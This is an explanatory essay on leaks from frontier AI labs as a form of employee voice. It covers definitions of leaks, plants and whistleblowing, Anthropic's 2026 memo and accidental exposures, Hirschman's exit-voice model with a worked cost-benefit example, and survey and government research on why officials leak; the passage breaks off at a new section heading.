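# Leaks from AI labs as employee voice, and what they reveal

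## What counts as a leak from an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google DeepMind). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the industry's safety practices twice a year, covers nine leading AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now called SpaceXAI.

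California law has a stricter test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Labs often don't disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so whether the law covers a lab can depend on facts that only insiders know.

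Safety is the most obvious reason for outsiders to want such facts. The California Legislature found that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, and SB 53 now requires them to report any critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days. The same act exempts those reports from public-records requests and lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The public therefore still depends largely on a lab's own account, or on an insider who talks, to learn whether the lab has had a serious accident.

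The other reasons are money and power. A rival can copy a product faster if it can see how the product works. Investors want to know what they are buying, and AsiaOne's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all moving toward stock-market listings by June 2026. Governments both regulate these companies and buy from them, and a private remark that becomes public can upset the relationship. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) recounts how a memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, jeopardized the company's talks with the Pentagon in March 2026.

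### Leaks, plants, accidents and whistleblowing

Newspapers use the word "leak" for several different kinds of event. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of leaking in the US government, reported that neither academics nor journalists had a settled definition. His working definition is a targeted disclosure of confidential information by an insider to a member of the media, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. He deliberately left open whether the disclosure must also be unauthorised. Anyone using leaks to learn about a lab's employees has to settle that question, because a disclosure the chief executive approved is evidence about the chief executive rather than the employees.

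A **leak** is non-public information that someone with access to it deliberately passes to an outsider, usually a reporter, without authorisation. Amodei's memo is a clear case. On Friday 27 February 2026, the same day that the government moved to cut Anthropic off, he wrote to Anthropic's staff about a contract that OpenAI had just struck with the Pentagon. The text appeared in the press the following Wednesday. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and added, "Anthropic did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so." The denial is believable because the memo made a delicate negotiation harder and it would be strange for a company to do that to itself, though a company would probably issue such a denial whether or not it was true.

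Amodei was denying a **plant**, a disclosure that looks like a leak but that the organisation's leaders approved. In AppleInsider's *Former Apple marketing manager describes company's 'controlled leaks'*, John Martellaro, a former senior marketing manager at Apple, says a senior executive would ask him to release a specific piece of information to a trusted person at a major news outlet, and to "idly mention" it in a phone call. CBS News' *Apple's Expert Leaking Preserves Plausible Deniability* adds that the method left no written proof, and lists testing a price and unsettling competitors among its uses. Martellaro's account of his own calls is first-hand, but he was guessing from the style of a Wall Street Journal story about Apple's coming tablet when he claimed that it was another plant. The Journal's readers could not check this, since a planted story and a leaked one can look identical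 in print.

Some disclosures fall between the two. An official may talk to a reporter with a superior's vague blessing, or in the belief that nobody will mind. Pozen coined the word "pleak" for these disclosures and argued that they make up much of what people call leaking in Washington. The phrase "internal memo" also doesn't show whether anyone broke a confidence. In the same week as the Amodei affair, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an internal memo that was already circulating on social media.

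An **accidental exposure** happens when an organisation makes internal material public by mistake. Journalists call these leaks too, and Anthropic had two in March 2026.

**Whistleblowing** means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, openly or anonymously. A leak can concern anything, including a product launch or a quarrel over salaries, and much whistleblowing stays inside the organisation. The two overlap when an employee takes evidence of wrongdoing to the press, and writers disagree about what to call that. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* counts it as external whistleblowing. Thomas (2017), in *Are leaks in the public interest?*, reserves the term for disclosures through authorised procedures that qualify the person for protection. SB 53 is closer to Thomas. It protects the employees it covers when they report a catastrophic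 danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not list journalists as recipients.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) bases this account on a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. Whether that would be leaking, whistleblowing or ordinary professional contact depends on what the information was, what the researchers were allowed to share, and what the recipient could do about it.

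### Two accidents at Anthropic

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could access them. Most were discarded images and logos from old blog posts. One was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, describing it as the most powerful the company had developed and a serious cybersecurity risk. Another detailed an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, and the title of a third mentioned an employee's parental leave.

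Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the software managing Anthropic's website treated every uploaded file as public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had done so for some files. Unpublished files did not appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the storage system could retrieve them without a login. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error in configuring the software.

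Five days later it happened again, when Anthropic released an update of Claude Code, its programming tool, on a public software-sharing platform and included the full original source code with the finished program. The code ran to around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, and a post on X soon pointed it out. It included the "harness", the software that gives the Claude model instructions and limits for using other tools, but not the model itself. A competitor could study the harness to improve a rival product. Anthropic called the episode "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." The headline of Nolan (2026) still used the verb "leaks": *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*.

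These episodes are decent evidence about Anthropic's operations. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025, so the same kind of mistake got past the company's checks twice in about fourteen months. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. It is less clear how unusual this makes Anthropic, because Nolan lists similar slips at Apple, Google and Nintendo.

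These accidental exposures are not evidence of dissent. Nobody at Anthropic decided to tell the public anything, and people can forget a privacy setting whether or not they are unhappy with their lab. Outside specialists examined the first set of files and traced the fault to the default setting, so the judgement that these were accidents does not rest only on the company's word. Someone counting "Anthropic leaks" in that month's headlines would find three, but only the memo was a leak.

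### From source to story

A leak reaches the public through several hands, and each of them drops or changes something.

A leak begins with the people who have access. Amodei's 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Only one of them had to pass it on for it to become public, and the published story would have looked the same whether only that person wanted the memo out or half the company did. The source also decides what to hand over, and can leave out the replies to a memo or any record of a meeting at which its author retracted half of it.

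Next a reporter has to establish that the material is genuine. The Mythos files came from an open server rather than a source, but they needed the same checking. Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge, to assess them, and Paz located and reviewed documents separately. Without a document, reporters look for several people who tell the same story. A Reuters investigation of November 2026 into security warnings at OpenAI drew on five sources, according to the summary in Radar Digital's *OpenAI*. At this stage reporters tend to drop claims they cannot confirm, including some true ones. They also tend to drop details that might identify the source, such as a job title, a team, or the date of a meeting. An outsider would need those details to judge whether the source had seen the events or heard about them from others.

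The reporter usually asks the company for comment, which lets the company help shape the story. When Fortune contacted Anthropic about the exposed files, Anthropic shut off access to them, confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change", a phrase that went into the headline. In the Reuters case, OpenAI disputed the criticism and said it protects its sensitive systems. A reader who has seen neither the systems nor the sources can do little more than note the disagreement.

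Publication changes the material again, partly through delay. The memo was five days old when it appeared, and Amodei complained the next day that it was already out of date. Retelling then reduces a long text to a phrase, and outlets choose different phrases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, put the insult to a rival's employees in the headline, while Axios chose the criticism of President Trump and The Decoder chose the charge that OpenAI's contract was "80% safety theater". Readers could check these headlines against the memo because the outlet that broke the story published the full text, as a programme note to The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026) points out. That check is not possible when a story is based on conversations.

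Readers almost never learn who the source is, because sources usually agree to talk only if they stay anonymous. Readers seldom learn the source's rank or motive, and sometimes cannot even tell whether the source works at the lab. A former employee, a contractor, or an investor with a forwarded copy could have supplied the same page. For example, the published text of the Amodei memo, which attacked OpenAI and the Trump administration, is equally consistent with a leaker who was embarrassed by it and one who admired it and wanted the world to see it.

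### Three readings of a leak

Commentators often assume that something has gone wrong in an organisation that leaks a lot, though Pozen disputed this for the US government. For an AI lab, "something has gone wrong" can mean at least three things.

One is **dissent**, in which the source objects to something the lab's leaders are doing and leaks to expose, stop or change it. Employees who object can also argue their case inside, resign, or keep quiet. Dissent can arise even in an organisation that works well. Suppose a researcher opposes a military contract, raises the objection with the board and gets a full and honest hearing. The board signs anyway, and the researcher goes to a newspaper. The internal channel worked, and the researcher may disagree with the decision without doubting the leaders' good faith.

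Another is **weak internal channels**. An internal channel is a route for raising concerns within the company, such as a manager, a hotline or a safety committee. It is weak if concerns raised through it do not reliably reach someone who can act, or if using it brings punishment. As a rough yardstick, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting process that gives the person who reported a monthly update and the board a quarterly one. According to Ethical Systems, the great majority of employees who report a problem tell someone inside, and people turn to the press or a government agency after organisations punish or discourage internal reports. A lab could have weak channels without any dissent over its direction. For example, an engineer who admires the company and its leaders might report a security hole twice to an inbox that nobody reads, then tell a journalist.

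The last is **low trust**: employees do not expect the leaders to tell them the truth, keep promises or treat them fairly. It differs from weak channels because it concerns what people believe about those in charge, not how well a reporting system works. Staff may still assume that management lies to them about other things even if a hotline handles every complaint properly. Employees can also distrust leaders without disagreeing with them about policy. Someone who has no objection to the company's approach to safety or strategy might leak plans for a share sale because they expect the company to short-change its staff and think that publicity will make that harder.

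A single leak can fit all three readings or none of them. Thomas lists revenge, notoriety and currying favour with a journalist among the reasons people leak, and such motives can arise even in a well-run lab whose staff mostly agree with its leaders. A leak supports a reading only to the extent that the leak would have been less likely if that reading were false.

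## When does an unhappy employee leak instead of objecting inside, quitting or staying silent?

To judge how likely a leak would have been at a healthy lab, an outsider needs some idea of what else the source could have done. Much of the research on how unhappy members of an organisation respond starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

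Hirschman began with organisations in decline, such as a company whose product is getting worse or a party that has drifted from its supporters. The people who notice can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. Voice ranges from grumbling to a supervisor to organised protest. A later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), noted that the two are not mutually exclusive. A researcher might argue against a policy for six months, then resign and explain why in public.

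Leaders can tell from a run of resignations that something is wrong, but not what. An employee who objects explains the problem, but objecting takes effort, may annoy the boss, and achieves nothing if nobody listens.

Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service even though lorries competed for its freight. The shippers who minded most switched to lorries, and they were the ones who would otherwise have made trouble for the managers. The state covered the railway's losses, so the missing revenue did not worry the managers much either. Hirschman expected the same at a failing school, where the parents who care most about quality move their children first.

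An AI lab could lose its critics in this way. If the ten researchers most worried about safety all join a rival, there may be nobody left to raise their concerns. But leaders have more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave, so a researcher with a standing offer elsewhere has more influence. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy.

Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal member puts up with decline for longer, hoping that someone can reverse it, and has more reason to speak up in the meantime. Loyal members need not be obedient, and may be the organization's most persistent critics. A threat to resign also carries more weight from someone who plainly does not want to go.

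Two other points in the book are relevant to AI labs. First, leaving does not always let a person escape the problem. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a town whose public schools are getting worse. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a lab is building something dangerous to everyone does not reduce the danger by changing employer. Second, employees can be formally allowed to object and still have very little influence. In the Johnson administration, officials who doubted the Vietnam War were tolerated as house critics, but their superiors discounted in advance whatever they were going to say.

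In 1983 Dan Farrell, a management researcher, added a fourth response to the scheme, neglect, in which the employee stays, doesn't complain, and does the bare minimum. He sorted the responses by whether they were active or passive and constructive or destructive (Taggart and Bedwell, 2023, *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*). Voice is active and constructive, exit active and destructive, loyalty passive and constructive, and neglect passive and destructive. Loyalty and neglect can look the same from outside, so if nobody hears complaints from a lab, its staff might be patiently expecting things to improve or might have given up.

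### Is leaking a kind of voice?

Like voice, a dissent leak is meant to change something. Unlike an ordinary objection, it is addressed to people outside the organisation and is usually anonymous. Unlike someone who resigns, a leaker who isn't discovered keeps their job, salary and access, and so can leak again.

Many managers would refuse to call leaking "voice" because they see it as breaking a promise of confidentiality and going behind colleagues' backs. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) similarly reserves "voice" for attempts to persuade management and classifies secret disclosures to outsiders as "sabotage".

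Hirschman's own definition of voice is wider and includes various kinds of protest, among them "those that are meant to mobilize public opinion". In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he also described voice as complaining "while continuing as a member or customer" in the hope of improving matters, which fits a leaker who stays on. Loyalty in his sense means attachment, but not necessarily to a particular person or thing, so an employee can be devoted to a lab's stated mission and leak because they think the chief executive has abandoned it.

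The objection is right, though, that a source who only wants revenge isn't exercising voice on any definition. It is also right that leaking works differently from raising a concern inside. An employee who raises a concern inside relies on persuasion or the implied threat of leaving, and the manager can reply, correct a mistake or offer a compromise. A leak works through pressure from customers, regulators or other staff, and leaders can't negotiate with someone they can't identify. A dissent leak is therefore a blunt form of voice, and it may be disloyal to particular people even when it is loyal to the organisation's purpose.

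### A simple model of the choice

The choice is easier to follow as arithmetic. Suppose the employee compares each option by this rule:

*net value = (chance that the action brings about the change × value of the change to the employee) − expected cost*

The chance here is how much an action raises the probability of success above what it would otherwise be. Silence therefore has a net value of zero, because it adds no chance of success and has no downside.

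Suppose an engineer at an imaginary lab believes its leaders are about to release a model before its safety tests are finished. The engineer would give up $200,000 to see the tests completed, and weighs four options. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

- **Objecting inside** has a 5% chance of working, worth $10,000. The expected cost is $15,000, mostly from an irritated manager and a slower promotion. The net value is −$5,000.
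- **Leaking** has a 20% chance of working, worth $40,000. The engineer puts the risk of being caught at 5%. Getting caught would cost $400,000: $100,000 in unvested equity (shares that an employee forfeits by leaving too early) and $300,000 in lost earnings, legal bills and damaged reputation. The expected cost is 5% of $400,000, or $20,000, and the net value is +$20,000.
- **Quitting in public** has a 10% chance of working, worth $20,000. It costs the engineer the $100,000 of equity for certain, and the next job is worth $20,000 less. The net value is −$100,000.
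- **Silence** is worth zero.

This engineer leaks. The table changes one input at a time from that starting point.

| Net value in thousands of dollars | Object inside | Leak | Quit in public | Say nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −5 | +20 | −100 | 0 | Leak |
| Internal objection has a 30% chance of working | +45 | +20 | −100 | 0 | Object inside |
| Risk of being caught rises to 15% | −5 | −20 | −100 | 0 | Say nothing |
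| Unvested equity rises to $1 million | −5 | −25 | −1,000 | 0 | Say nothing |
| A rival's job is worth $150,000 more, not $20,000 less | −5 | +20 | +70 | 0 | Quit in public |

An effective internal channel leads the engineer to object inside instead of leaking, even if the rewards and penalties for leaking stay the same. Objecting becomes the better choice once its chance of success passes 17.5%, although a leak would still be slightly more likely to succeed.

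Raising the risk of detection also stops the leak, but the engineer stays silent rather than going to a manager, because objecting inside is still a losing option. The leaders then hear less than they did when newspapers were printing their memos. In this example, the engineer switches from leaking to silence when the risk of being caught reaches 10%.

Unvested equity discourages quitting more than leaking, because someone who quits loses all of it, while someone who leaks loses it only if caught. Each extra dollar of it lowers the value of quitting by a dollar and the value of leaking by only five cents. With no equity at stake, quitting in public would be worth zero to this engineer, the same as staying silent. With a moderate amount, quitting is worse than silence but leaking is still attractive. Above $500,000, even the small risk of losing the shares is too much, and staying silent is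 the best option. A lab that pays heavily in deferred shares could therefore have few public resignations and few leaks even though many of its staff object to what it is doing.

The rival's offer makes quitting the best choice, but most of the gain is pay. Of the $70,000 net value, $50,000 is the engineer's gain from changing jobs, after subtracting the forfeited equity, and only $20,000 comes from the chance that quitting makes the lab change course. The engineer would leave even without the objection. A departure to a generous competitor is therefore weak evidence of dissent, even if the person's farewell post cites an objection. The example also assumes that the rival would withdraw its offer from a known leaker. If the rival kept the offer open, getting caught would do the engineer less harm, so leaking would be more attractive.

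The model leaves out loyalty and what other employees might do. If betraying the confidence of colleagues would trouble the engineer as much as losing $25,000, the value of leaking in the starting case falls from +$20,000 to −$5,000, and the engineer stays quiet. If the engineer instead thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will leak the same plan, the engineer's own leak adds only ten percentage points to the chance of success, and its net value drops to zero. When thousands of people receive the same memo, each can wait for someone else to take the risk.

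Money is also an odd measure of moral conviction. If the engineer thinks the release could kill people, they might value stopping it at $2 million, or at a sum so large that the calculation is no longer useful. At $2 million, leaking is worth $340,000 even with a 15% risk of being caught. Tougher detection would therefore tend to deter people who care mildly, but not those who care a great deal or have little to lose.

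### What surveys and case studies found

The studies below test whether people who face a harmful order behave roughly as the model assumes. The people studied were government employees, whose jobs are often better protected than those of AI lab staff and who seldom hold shares in their employer.

The most detailed numbers come from an online survey of Brazilian federal civil servants that Schuster and colleagues ran between July and September 2017, under President Michel Temer. They chose that period because a civil servant who resisted Temer's government was plausibly defending the public interest. Temer had taken office after a disputed impeachment, had recently appeared on tape seeming to engage in bribery, and had an approval rating as low as 3%. The researchers invited 26,616 people at 14 institutions, of whom 3,999 responded and about 1,700 completed the questions used for the main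 analysis.

The survey asked people to imagine being convinced that a policy management insisted on was against the public interest and could do society significant harm. It then asked how often they would expect to react in various ways, from "never" to "always or almost always". The table shows the share who answered at least "often".

| Expected reaction | At least "often" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
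| Try privately to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Try privately to inform outside groups or the media about the harm | 30.4% |
| Try privately to disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
| Try privately to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

Objecting openly was by far the most popular response, and going outside the organization was nearly as popular as quitting. The fourth item in the table is only an approximate measure of leaking, because it combines the media with outside groups, and a person could tell a charity about a policy's harm without revealing anything confidential. The answers are also predictions about an imaginary case. Ticking a box to say one would alert the press carries no risk, and people who feel strongly may be more likely to answer such a survey, although the researchers found no sign that early respondents were more public-spirited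 than late ones.

Schuster and colleagues combined the four private reactions into a single "sabotage" score, which they used for most of their analysis. People were less willing to commit sabotage if they thought the government could easily dismiss them or if their work was closely supervised. Neither factor was significantly associated with objecting to management or quitting. This pattern matches the row of the worked example in which a higher risk of being caught produces silence.

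That gives the model some support, but it is a correlation in one survey, and it concerns the combined score. Of the four questions, the one about outside groups and the media had the weakest link to that score, so fear might affect leaking less than it affects quiet disobedience. Schuster and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of US federal employees by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander, which found that the likelihood and type of retribution had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to rebel. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilians have fewer good private jobs to fall back on, which would make dismissal more frightening. By that reasoning, a sought-after AI researcher should resemble the Americans more than the Brazilians, unless being dismissed would mean losing unvested shares.

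In the Brazilian survey, people who would quit were also more willing to use covert methods. About 11% of those who would often quit were also willing to engage in sabotage, against 3% of the rest. Of the people who would use any of the covert methods, 73.7% would also object to management and 40.2% would quit. This goes against the model in one respect. The model makes the four options compete, and leaking appeals partly because it lets a person stay, so people who rule out quitting should be the most willing to use covert methods. One explanation for the survey result is that strong feeling makes every response more attractive. The people who scored highest on a scale of motivation to serve the public were more willing to object, to quit and to sabotage, with the largest difference for objecting and the smallest for sabotage. A person who is ready to leave may also have less to lose by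 getting caught. Under either explanation, leaks and resignations should tend to happen together.

Scandinavian officials seem more reluctant to take their concerns outside. In *Speaking truth to power*, Niklasson, Christiansen and Öhberg (2019) surveyed ministry staff in Denmark and Sweden about legal proposals that the staff believed would severely harm the country. They compared permanent civil servants with political advisers, who owe their posts to the politicians they serve. The advisers were more likely to object internally, as the researchers expected. The researchers also expected the civil servants to object more externally, but neither group was particularly keen to do so.

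This result covers all external voice, not only leaking, but it does show that closeness to a leader can make internal objection more likely. An adviser who sees the minister every day has a better chance of changing the minister's mind, and probably feels more attached to the minister. The Scandinavian and Brazilian surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of staff, so the gap between their results may not reflect the quality of the governments. Niklasson and colleagues also found that willingness to object depended on the kind and level of politicisation in a ministry, so it could differ even between two orderly governments.

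Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, studied cases rather than using questionnaires. She uses the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret. Schuster and colleagues based their survey partly on her list of 30 methods that dissatisfied officials use. The list includes "Leak information" as well as stalling, ghostwriting testimony for friendly interest groups, confronting the person responsible, and quitting. O'Leary did not measure how often people choose to leak. Her cases also begin with somebody who rebelled, so they cannot show how many people in the same position did nothing.

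According to O'Leary, officials turn to guerrilla methods when the alternatives have greater drawbacks or don't work, and above all when a policy offends their sense of right and wrong. These reasons roughly match the three inputs of the model. *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (Diepenbrock, 2017) reports her examples. They include Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked to reporters during Watergate, and scientists at the Seattle office of the Environmental Protection Agency, who secretly agreed on a common strategy in the 1980s and failed to carry out orders they opposed. The Seattle case is a warning that employees can organise serious dissent without leaking.

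O'Leary also told Diepenbrock that suppressing professionals makes them more likely to rebel. This seems to conflict with the Brazilian finding that closely supervised staff were less willing to commit sabotage. Both could be right if supervision mainly raises the risk of getting caught, while a ban on speaking stops people from objecting internally and makes them angrier about the policy. O'Leary also thought contractors were more willing to disclose information, because they often feel less allegiance to the organisation. AI labs use contractors too, so a leaker's feelings may reveal little about those of the permanent staff.

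Taggart and Bedwell came closer to studying ordinary leaking, but they interviewed only 12 employees, from four US agencies that manage public land, between August 2019 and July 2020. None admitted to leaking, but one described colleagues who sent monitoring results to environmental groups involved in lawsuits and withheld them from the permit holder. The same interviewee said others told outsiders exactly which records to request under freedom-of-information law. Taggart and Bedwell classed all this as sabotage because of what they believed the employees intended. The evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how common such behavior is.

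The same interviews suggest that rank affects the choice. Senior and experienced staff described many ways to respond to a policy they disliked, such as explaining the law to a political appointee. One junior field worker had not realised that disagreeing was allowed. In Brazil, too, managers were more willing than other staff to object or quit, and less willing to commit sabotage. An internal channel that works well for a vice-president may be almost useless to a new engineer, so staff at one lab can fall into different rows of the worked example.

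### Predictions for dissent, weak channels and low trust

Each of the three readings of a leak corresponds to a change in a different part of the model.

Employees who disagree with the lab's course put a higher value on changing it, which makes every active response more attractive. If the engineer in the starting case valued the change at $2 million, objecting inside would be worth $85,000, quitting in public $80,000 and leaking $380,000. Colleagues with different savings, ranks and temperaments would choose differently, so a lab with widespread dissent should produce internal arguments, open letters and public resignations as well as leaks, and the leaks should concern the disputed policy.

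Weak internal channels make objections less likely to work or riskier to raise. Employees who would have objected inside then leak or stay silent instead, while quitting is no more appealing than before. Leaks should therefore increase without a matching rise in resignations, and often come from people whose complaints went nowhere. Repairing the channel should reduce such leaks, though this doesn't settle whether hotlines do so in practice.

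Employees who distrust their leaders will expect an objection to fail and fear punishment for it, however well the reporting system runs. They will also be less reluctant to leak or quit, and their shares will give them less reason to stay if they doubt that the company will honour its promises about those shares. Leaks and resignations should therefore increase while internal objections fall. Outsiders can see resignations but rarely know how many people objected in private, so they can't easily tell low trust from dissent from the counts alone. The content of the leaks is a better clue, because distrustful employees have reason to leak about broken promises, pay, and differences between what leaders told staff and what they told everyone else. A new hotline would do little for these employees, because they would expect the same leaders to control what happened to their reports.

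## What has research on government leaking found?

The most complete research on leaking covers Washington. The surveys of civil servants described above asked people to imagine how they would react to a harmful policy, but much of the Washington research is about officials who did leak. A surprising number of them were near the top of government.

### Why officials leak

In 1984 Stephen Hess, a scholar of government and the press, published a list of six motives for leaking. He revisited it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in *On administration leaks* (Hess, 2017), and Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* reprints his longer version. The table adds an example of each motive, some from Hess and others from Benton Institute's *White House leakers leak about leaking*, KSL's *All types of leaks* and The Christian Science Monitor's *The dichotomy of intelligence leaks*.

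| Motive | What the source wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ego | To feel important | An assistant tells a reporter about quarrels among the bosses |
| Goodwill | A favour from the reporter later | An official passes on something overheard that has nothing to do with their own work |
| Policy | To help or hurt a proposal | Daniel Ellsberg, a defence contractor, gives the New York Times the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of decisions about the Vietnam War (1971) |
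| Animus | To settle a grudge | White House staff leak against colleagues out of what one official called "personal vendettas" |
| Trial balloon | To see how people react to a plan | Someone gives reporters early word of a budget proposal |
| Whistleblowing | To expose an abuse | Officials tell the New York Times that the government is eavesdropping without warrants (2005) |

Of the motives for leaking, only whistleblowing has to involve an objection to what the leaders are doing. A policy leak may involve one too, but it may equally be an attempt to help them. A trial balloon is a plant if the leaders approved it. In the longer version that Adweek reprints, Hess suspected that people who leak a trial balloon usually want the proposal to fail, because opposition is easier to stir up than support.

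He also guessed from experience that ego was the most frequent cause of leaking, though perhaps not of the major leaks. He acknowledged that others disagreed. Pozen notes that former officials and academics give policy leaks a larger role. He also adds types missing from the list, including leaks between rival agencies, counter-leaks that rebut an earlier story, and lazy leaks that serve no purpose. Officials also suspect leaks where none occurred. Anthony Scaramucci, an aide to President Trump, suggested that the release of his financial disclosure form might be a felony, but according to KSL it was released through a public-records request.

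In the mid-1980s, Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed hundreds of current and former officials, nearly all at the rank of assistant secretary or above, and half replied. Martin Linsky's book *Impact* (1986) reports that 42% of those who replied said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Linsky read this as an admission that they had done it. Pozen knew of no other poll of US officials on the subject.

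Because the response rate was low, the true share who had ever leaked could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the people who didn't respond had leaked, to 71%, if all of them had. The survey's designers thought 42% was probably too low. Even 21% would be high for people who run large parts of the government.

The most common reasons senior officials gave were to counter false or misleading information, to gain attention for an issue or option, and to consolidate support outside government. These answers don't rule out vanity and spite as motives, because the survey asked why leaking would be *appropriate*, and few people would offer revenge as an answer. Officials who spoke anonymously in the Benton Institute piece were blunter. One said the most common substantive leaks came from people who had lost an internal argument and wanted one more chance to win it.

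Reporters and insiders have long said that senior people leak more than junior staff. Pozen gives plausible reasons for this. Senior officials meet reporters as part of the job, know newsworthy things, and can benefit when coverage shifts a policy their way. Most career civil servants have little to gain and much to lose. But no matching survey of junior staff exists, and reporters may overestimate the share of leaks from the top because they know senior officials best.

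### Harsh laws and rare punishment

Pozen's *The Leaky Leviathan* examines why the government rarely prosecutes leakers. The Espionage Act of 1917 and other statutes make almost any deliberate leak of classified information a potential crime, yet in the 96 years to 2013 the government prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen put the indictment rate below 0.3%, even counting only leaks that intelligence agencies had referred to the Justice Department or officials had documented publicly.

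The usual explanation was that leakers are hard to catch and hard to try, since reporters protect their sources and a trial can expose more secrets. Pozen thought this was partly true, but he found too many tools lying unused:

- The FBI identified suspects in 14 of the 26 leak cases it investigated between 2005 and 2009, though it may have opened only the promising ones.
- The Justice Department's own rules make it a last resort to subpoena journalists, although the courts would often allow it.
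- Congress passed a law in 1980 to let prosecutors handle classified evidence safely, and leak prosecutions did not noticeably increase.
- Agencies can suspend or fire a leaker without any trial. When Pozen requested records of such penalties for media leaks, the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found none.

The last item is the strongest evidence, because workplace discipline avoids the problems of a public trial. It isn't conclusive, though, because a records office can miss cases.

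Pozen's explanation was that leaders benefit from a leaky government, and his main argument concerned plants, which are leaks that leaders have approved. In 2012 newspapers quoted unnamed officials on the CIA's secret drone strikes in Yemen and reported that the Yemeni government had consented to them. Pozen asked readers to suppose that the White House had approved these disclosures. It could then defend the strikes to the American public without embarrassing Yemen's leaders or having to answer follow-up questions. This would work only if readers couldn't be sure that the White House was the source.

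Pozen writes that "Plants need to be watered with leaks," and some invented numbers show how real leaks make plants harder to spot. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a year from unnamed officials, and 40 of them are plants. A reader with no other information should put the chance that any one story is a plant at 40%. If a crackdown then prevents 50 of the 60 unauthorised disclosures, 40 of the remaining 50 stories are plants, and the chance rises to 80%.

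Pozen described other benefits. Voters may trust a secretive government more if they expect its worst secrets to come out. Officials who can't get the president's attention can make their argument through the press instead. Congress and the press learn enough from leaks that they don't force an overhaul of the secrecy system. Pozen thought a practice could survive because it suited powerful people, even if they were furious about particular leaks, and he did not claim that anyone had planned it.

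### Pleaks and quiet punishment

Much of this leaking consists of what Pozen called pleaks, which fall between a plant and a leak. To judge how far a disclosure was authorised, he proposed asking how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure matches what the president wants, and whether the president would accept that sort of official revealing it in that way. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave newspapers many National Security Agency files, scores near zero on all three. A secretary of state who tells a reporter about a negotiation without clearing it with the White House scores fairly high on the first and may do well on the others.

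Pleaks, disclosures that are neither clearly authorized nor clearly unauthorized, make strict enforcement awkward because investigators would have to establish who had approved what. Few administrations would want to repeat what happened in the 2000s, when a special prosecutor pursued one such case, the disclosure that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. One reporter spent 85 days in jail, and the vice-president's chief of staff was convicted of perjury and obstruction.

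Leaders do punish leakers, but mostly in private. Pozen interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, most of them lawyers and nearly all anonymous, and identified three methods: shaming, shunning and exile. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, reportedly called in suspects, occasionally including cabinet secretaries, and shouted at them. After a White House official accused a State Department aide of leaking about Africa policy, the aide was no longer welcome at strategy meetings. Morton Halperin lost his place on President Nixon's national security staff when colleagues suspected him of telling the New York Times about the secret bombing of Cambodia.

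None of this requires proof, and it hurts senior officials because their influence depends on access. It is little use against junior staff like Chelsea Manning, the army private who sent diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, because they don't belong to an inner circle. Pozen concluded that senior officials are expected only to avoid serious harm to the country or the president's agenda, while their juniors are forbidden to disclose anything. Junior officials therefore face a greater, though still small, risk of formal punishment.

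### Sagar's reply

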